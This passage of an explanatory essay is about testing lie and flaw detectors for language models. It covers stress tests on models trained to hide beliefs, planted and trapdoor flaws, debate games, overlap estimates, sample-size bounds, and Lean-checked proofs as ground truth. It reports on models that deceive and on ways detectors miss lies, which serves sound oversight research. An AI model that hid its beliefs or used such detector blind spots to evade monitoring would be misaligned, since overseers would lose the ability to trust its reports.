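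The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt asked for lies, the three detectors that did not read the written reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the 13 trained models, their medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had used models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes but may still be useful alongside other evidence.

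Cooney and colleagues also examined seven earlier families of test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Earlier results are therefore hard to interpret. If a model only learned to repeat a false statement, a detector that flagged no lie may have worked correctly, and a detector that flagged one may have been responding to something else.

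### Easier cases and planted flaws

Every test of a flaw detector needs a source of right answers that the judge does not have, or a substitute for one.

| Test | Where the right answer comes from | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Train on easy cases and test on hard ones | Experimenters can still solve the hard ones | Cases that nobody can solve |
| Plant a flaw in a copy of a sound argument | Whoever planted it | Flaws that people would not think of |
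| Withhold facts from the judge | The experimenters' own knowledge | Flaws that experimenters could not find either |
| Wait for a verdict | Events or later research | Flaws that never come to light |
| Compare independent detectors | Agreement replaces it | Mistakes that the detectors share |

Tests of whether detectors generalize from easy to hard cases have given good results in the quirky models and poor results in the 2026 stress tests. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests whether probes detect lying in general by training them on lies that an instruction requested and scoring them on up to three other types of lie. Much also depends on the training data, which *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) identifies as the biggest difference between the eight earlier linear probes it compares.

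A probe can work on new kinds of flaws only if they share something inside the model with the flaws it was trained on, and Smith and colleagues do not assume that they do. Their example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, but the program may have no component that represents them, because it finds each one through a separate search. If flawed arguments arise in the same way, a probe could do well on every kind in its training set and fail on a new one.

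Planting a flaw in a copy of a sound argument keeps the subject, length and difficulty the same, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting hard problems. But the editing may leave traces, so the sound copies need harmless edits of a similar size. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows why such controls matter. It replaced the models' replies with text that gave no answer, so the replies no longer differed in honesty, yet probes could still tell apart conversations with different instructions. A high score on real lies could therefore come partly from detecting the instruction to lie.

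Whoever plants a flaw knows where it is, whereas nobody knows where the flaw in an obfuscated argument is. Brown-Cohen and Irving's trapdoor idea suggests a way to create an unlocated flaw that the experimenter can still locate:

1. The experimenter multiplies two large secret primes to get N, and asks a model to argue that N is prime.
2. The model divides the numbers from 2 to √N into 1,024 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of N.
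3. Exactly one claim is false, because only the smaller prime lies below √N. The experimenter knows which claim it is.
4. The model can run a primality test and learn that the conclusion is false, but if N is too large to factor, it cannot find the false claim.

A good detector should reject the conclusion but do no better than chance at picking the interval. If it did better than chance, something in the experiment would be revealing the answer. No known study has tried this. Success would be only a first step, since these arguments look much less natural than the physics debates.

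### Judges who know less than the experimenters

Experimenters who know the right answers can withhold them from two judges and show a detector's readings to only one. Comparing the judges' accuracy would measure how much the readings help. It would also show whether the judge who sees the readings ignores good ones or trusts bad ones.

Smith and colleagues suggest testing lie detectors in games where players gain by lying, and they mention debate as a possible setting. Two equally good players should each win half the time. If only one of them has a lie detector and it works, that player should win more often. Nobody has to label any lies, and about 400 games would be enough to measure the win rate to within 5 percentage points.

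The detector might learn features of the game instead of how to detect lies. In Werewolf, some players have a secret role that gives them reason to lie, so a detector that recognizes the role would do almost as well as one that recognizes lies. Smith and colleagues recommend testing on several related games. They also found that models might struggle to lie without private notes, but a player who could read those notes would probably spot the lies without a probe.

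The withheld facts are always ones that people know, so a human simulator that predicted a well-informed expert's verdict could pass all these tests.

### Verdicts that arrive later

A developer can also save the detector's readings and score them once the answer becomes known. This tests the detector on real flaws, including some that nobody would have thought to plant. But answers can take decades, and the flaws people eventually discover are probably easier to find than the ones they don't.

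A late verdict also shows what was true, which may differ from what the model believed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem, is a recent example. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that people had long assumed it was true, until OpenAI announced a disproof on October 26. A model that defended the hypothesis a year earlier had probably learned the same assumption. A probe that read the model's belief perfectly would not have flagged its argument, and this would be scored as a miss under the later verdict even though the model had hidden nothing.

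### Detectors that agree

Comparing two detectors can provide some evidence of how many flaws they miss, even without ground truth. Suppose one detector finds 80 flaws, another finds 75, and 60 appear on both lists. The second detector found 60 of the first one's 80, or three-quarters. If it finds three-quarters of all flaws, the total would be 75/0.75 = 100. Together the detectors found 95, so they would have missed 5. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, from the overlap between two rounds of trapping.

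This calculation assumes that somebody has removed the false alarms and that the detectors miss different flaws. If there were another 100 flaws that neither could detect, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 100. Two probes that read the same hidden states and were trained on similar examples are likely to miss the same flaws. Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it proves that at least one of them is wrong.

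### How many known flaws a test needs

A detector may also pass a test by luck. If it misses a share m of flaws, it will catch n independent flaws in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that m is below 5%, the test has to be long enough that a detector with a miss rate of exactly 5% would pass it at most 5% of the time:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The test therefore needs 59 known flaws, and the detector has to catch all of them. If it misses one, the test needs 93 flaws with no other misses. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 flaws with no misses. Likewise, showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% takes 299 sound arguments with no alarms. If only 1% of arguments have real flaws, someone checking at random will have to check about 5,900 arguments to find 59 flawed ones.

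The bound holds only for flaws of the kind sampled. A detector that catches 59 planted sign errors might still miss every obfuscated argument. Also, 59 versions of one trick don't count as 59 independent flaws, because a detector that catches one version will probably catch them all. A developer worried about six kinds of flaw needs 59 independent examples of each, or 354 in total, and cannot collect examples of a kind nobody knows how to recognize.

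### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics can settle with certainty whether a statement is true, even when the proof is too long to read. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on November 20. The proof has about 17 million lines, and Lean's developers confirmed it the next day. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in more than one version.

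A tester could have models write long arguments about statements already proved or disproved in Lean, withhold those results from the judge, and compare the results with the detector's readings. Disproofs would be especially useful because if Lean confirms that a statement is false, every argument for it must be flawed, even if nobody can find the false step. A proof is less useful, because people can argue badly for something true. For example, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes that mathematicians now believe Fermat's own proof of the theorem was wrong.

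A more recent example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. In October, staff at the company Axiom Math and dozens of AI agents finished translating it into 43.1 million lines of Lean, after 24 days of work. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the translation exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but in 34 places the new proof had to depart from the published one in a noteworthy way.

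The most serious problem was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is part of the classification. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues prove it another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. A probe that detects only whether a model represents a proof's conclusion as false should not flag the 1986 proof, because its conclusion is true.

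These errors would make better test material than planted ones, since they appeared naturally and some lasted for decades. But even if all 34 departures mark real flaws and a detector caught every one, the tester could conclude only that the detector's miss rate on such flaws was below about 8.4%. Because people wrote these proofs, the test would also cover only flaws a model notices when reading someone else's work, rather than flaws it knows about in its own.

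### A correct Lean proof of a flawed argument

To label a written argument with Lean, a tester must first translate it, and the translation can remove the flaw. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this proof in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. A tester who relied on Lean would have labelled the flawed proof as sound.

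The same problem affects research. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two proofs differ, though they do not claim that the written one is wrong. In one lemma, the written version bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker statement. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

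Checking one step at a time would give more useful labels, especially for a probe meant to locate errors. *FaithSieve* (2026) proposes this, but warns that the Lean statement must correspond to the right step and express its meaning. A failed translation would also be an ambiguous label, since either the step or the translation could be wrong.

People also have to confirm that a Lean theorem states the problem they care about. When OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound, five physicists checked that the Lean version matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they accepted the result without claiming to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Checking the match is much less work than checking every step, and it works because the problem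 has a precise statement, which most practical questions lack.

### From proofs to plans

A detector that works on mathematics may fail on plans and judgements. Lean checks what follows from stated assumptions, but plans often fail because an assumption about the world is wrong. To turn "this tax will raise money" into a theorem, someone would have to assume how companies will respond to the tax, which may be what people disagree about.

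Even theoretical physics is harder to formalize than mathematics. Newsbomb's *Για πρώτη φορά, υπολογιστής εντοπίζει σφάλμα σε σημαντική μελέτη φυσικής* describes how Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath tried to translate a widely cited 2006 paper into Lean. The paper gave a condition that was meant to guarantee a stable solution in a theory of Higgs particles, and he found a case where it did not. He says physicists tend to state fewer details than mathematicians, and sometimes make mistakes as a result. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, sees no reason why theoretical physics could not be formalized, but thinks this would ideally need a million lines of existing work to build on.

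Judgements can also go wrong without containing a false step. Someone who recommends a policy may state only true facts but give one too much weight. A detector trained on faulty proofs might not flag this error. Some questions have no definite answer, and Canavan and colleagues found that methods that did well on mathematics could give equally confident results on political opinions.

Models may also represent truth more clearly in mathematics because developers can train them on problems with known answers. Some people expect such training to also improve models on vague tasks that are hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cautions against treating models' good writing as evidence of this. Writing is also a vague task, but people can recognize good writing and so give models reliable feedback on it. Developers still need a better way to evaluate the hard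 tasks before they can tell whether success on easier ones carries over.

Forecasts that resolve within weeks or months could provide some labels outside mathematics. For example, a model could argue that a tax will raise a certain amount by the end of the quarter, and the developer could save the probe's reading until the revenue figures arrived. To bound the miss rate below 5%, the developer would need 59 forecasts that turned out wrong, and independent evidence that the model had expected each of them to fail.
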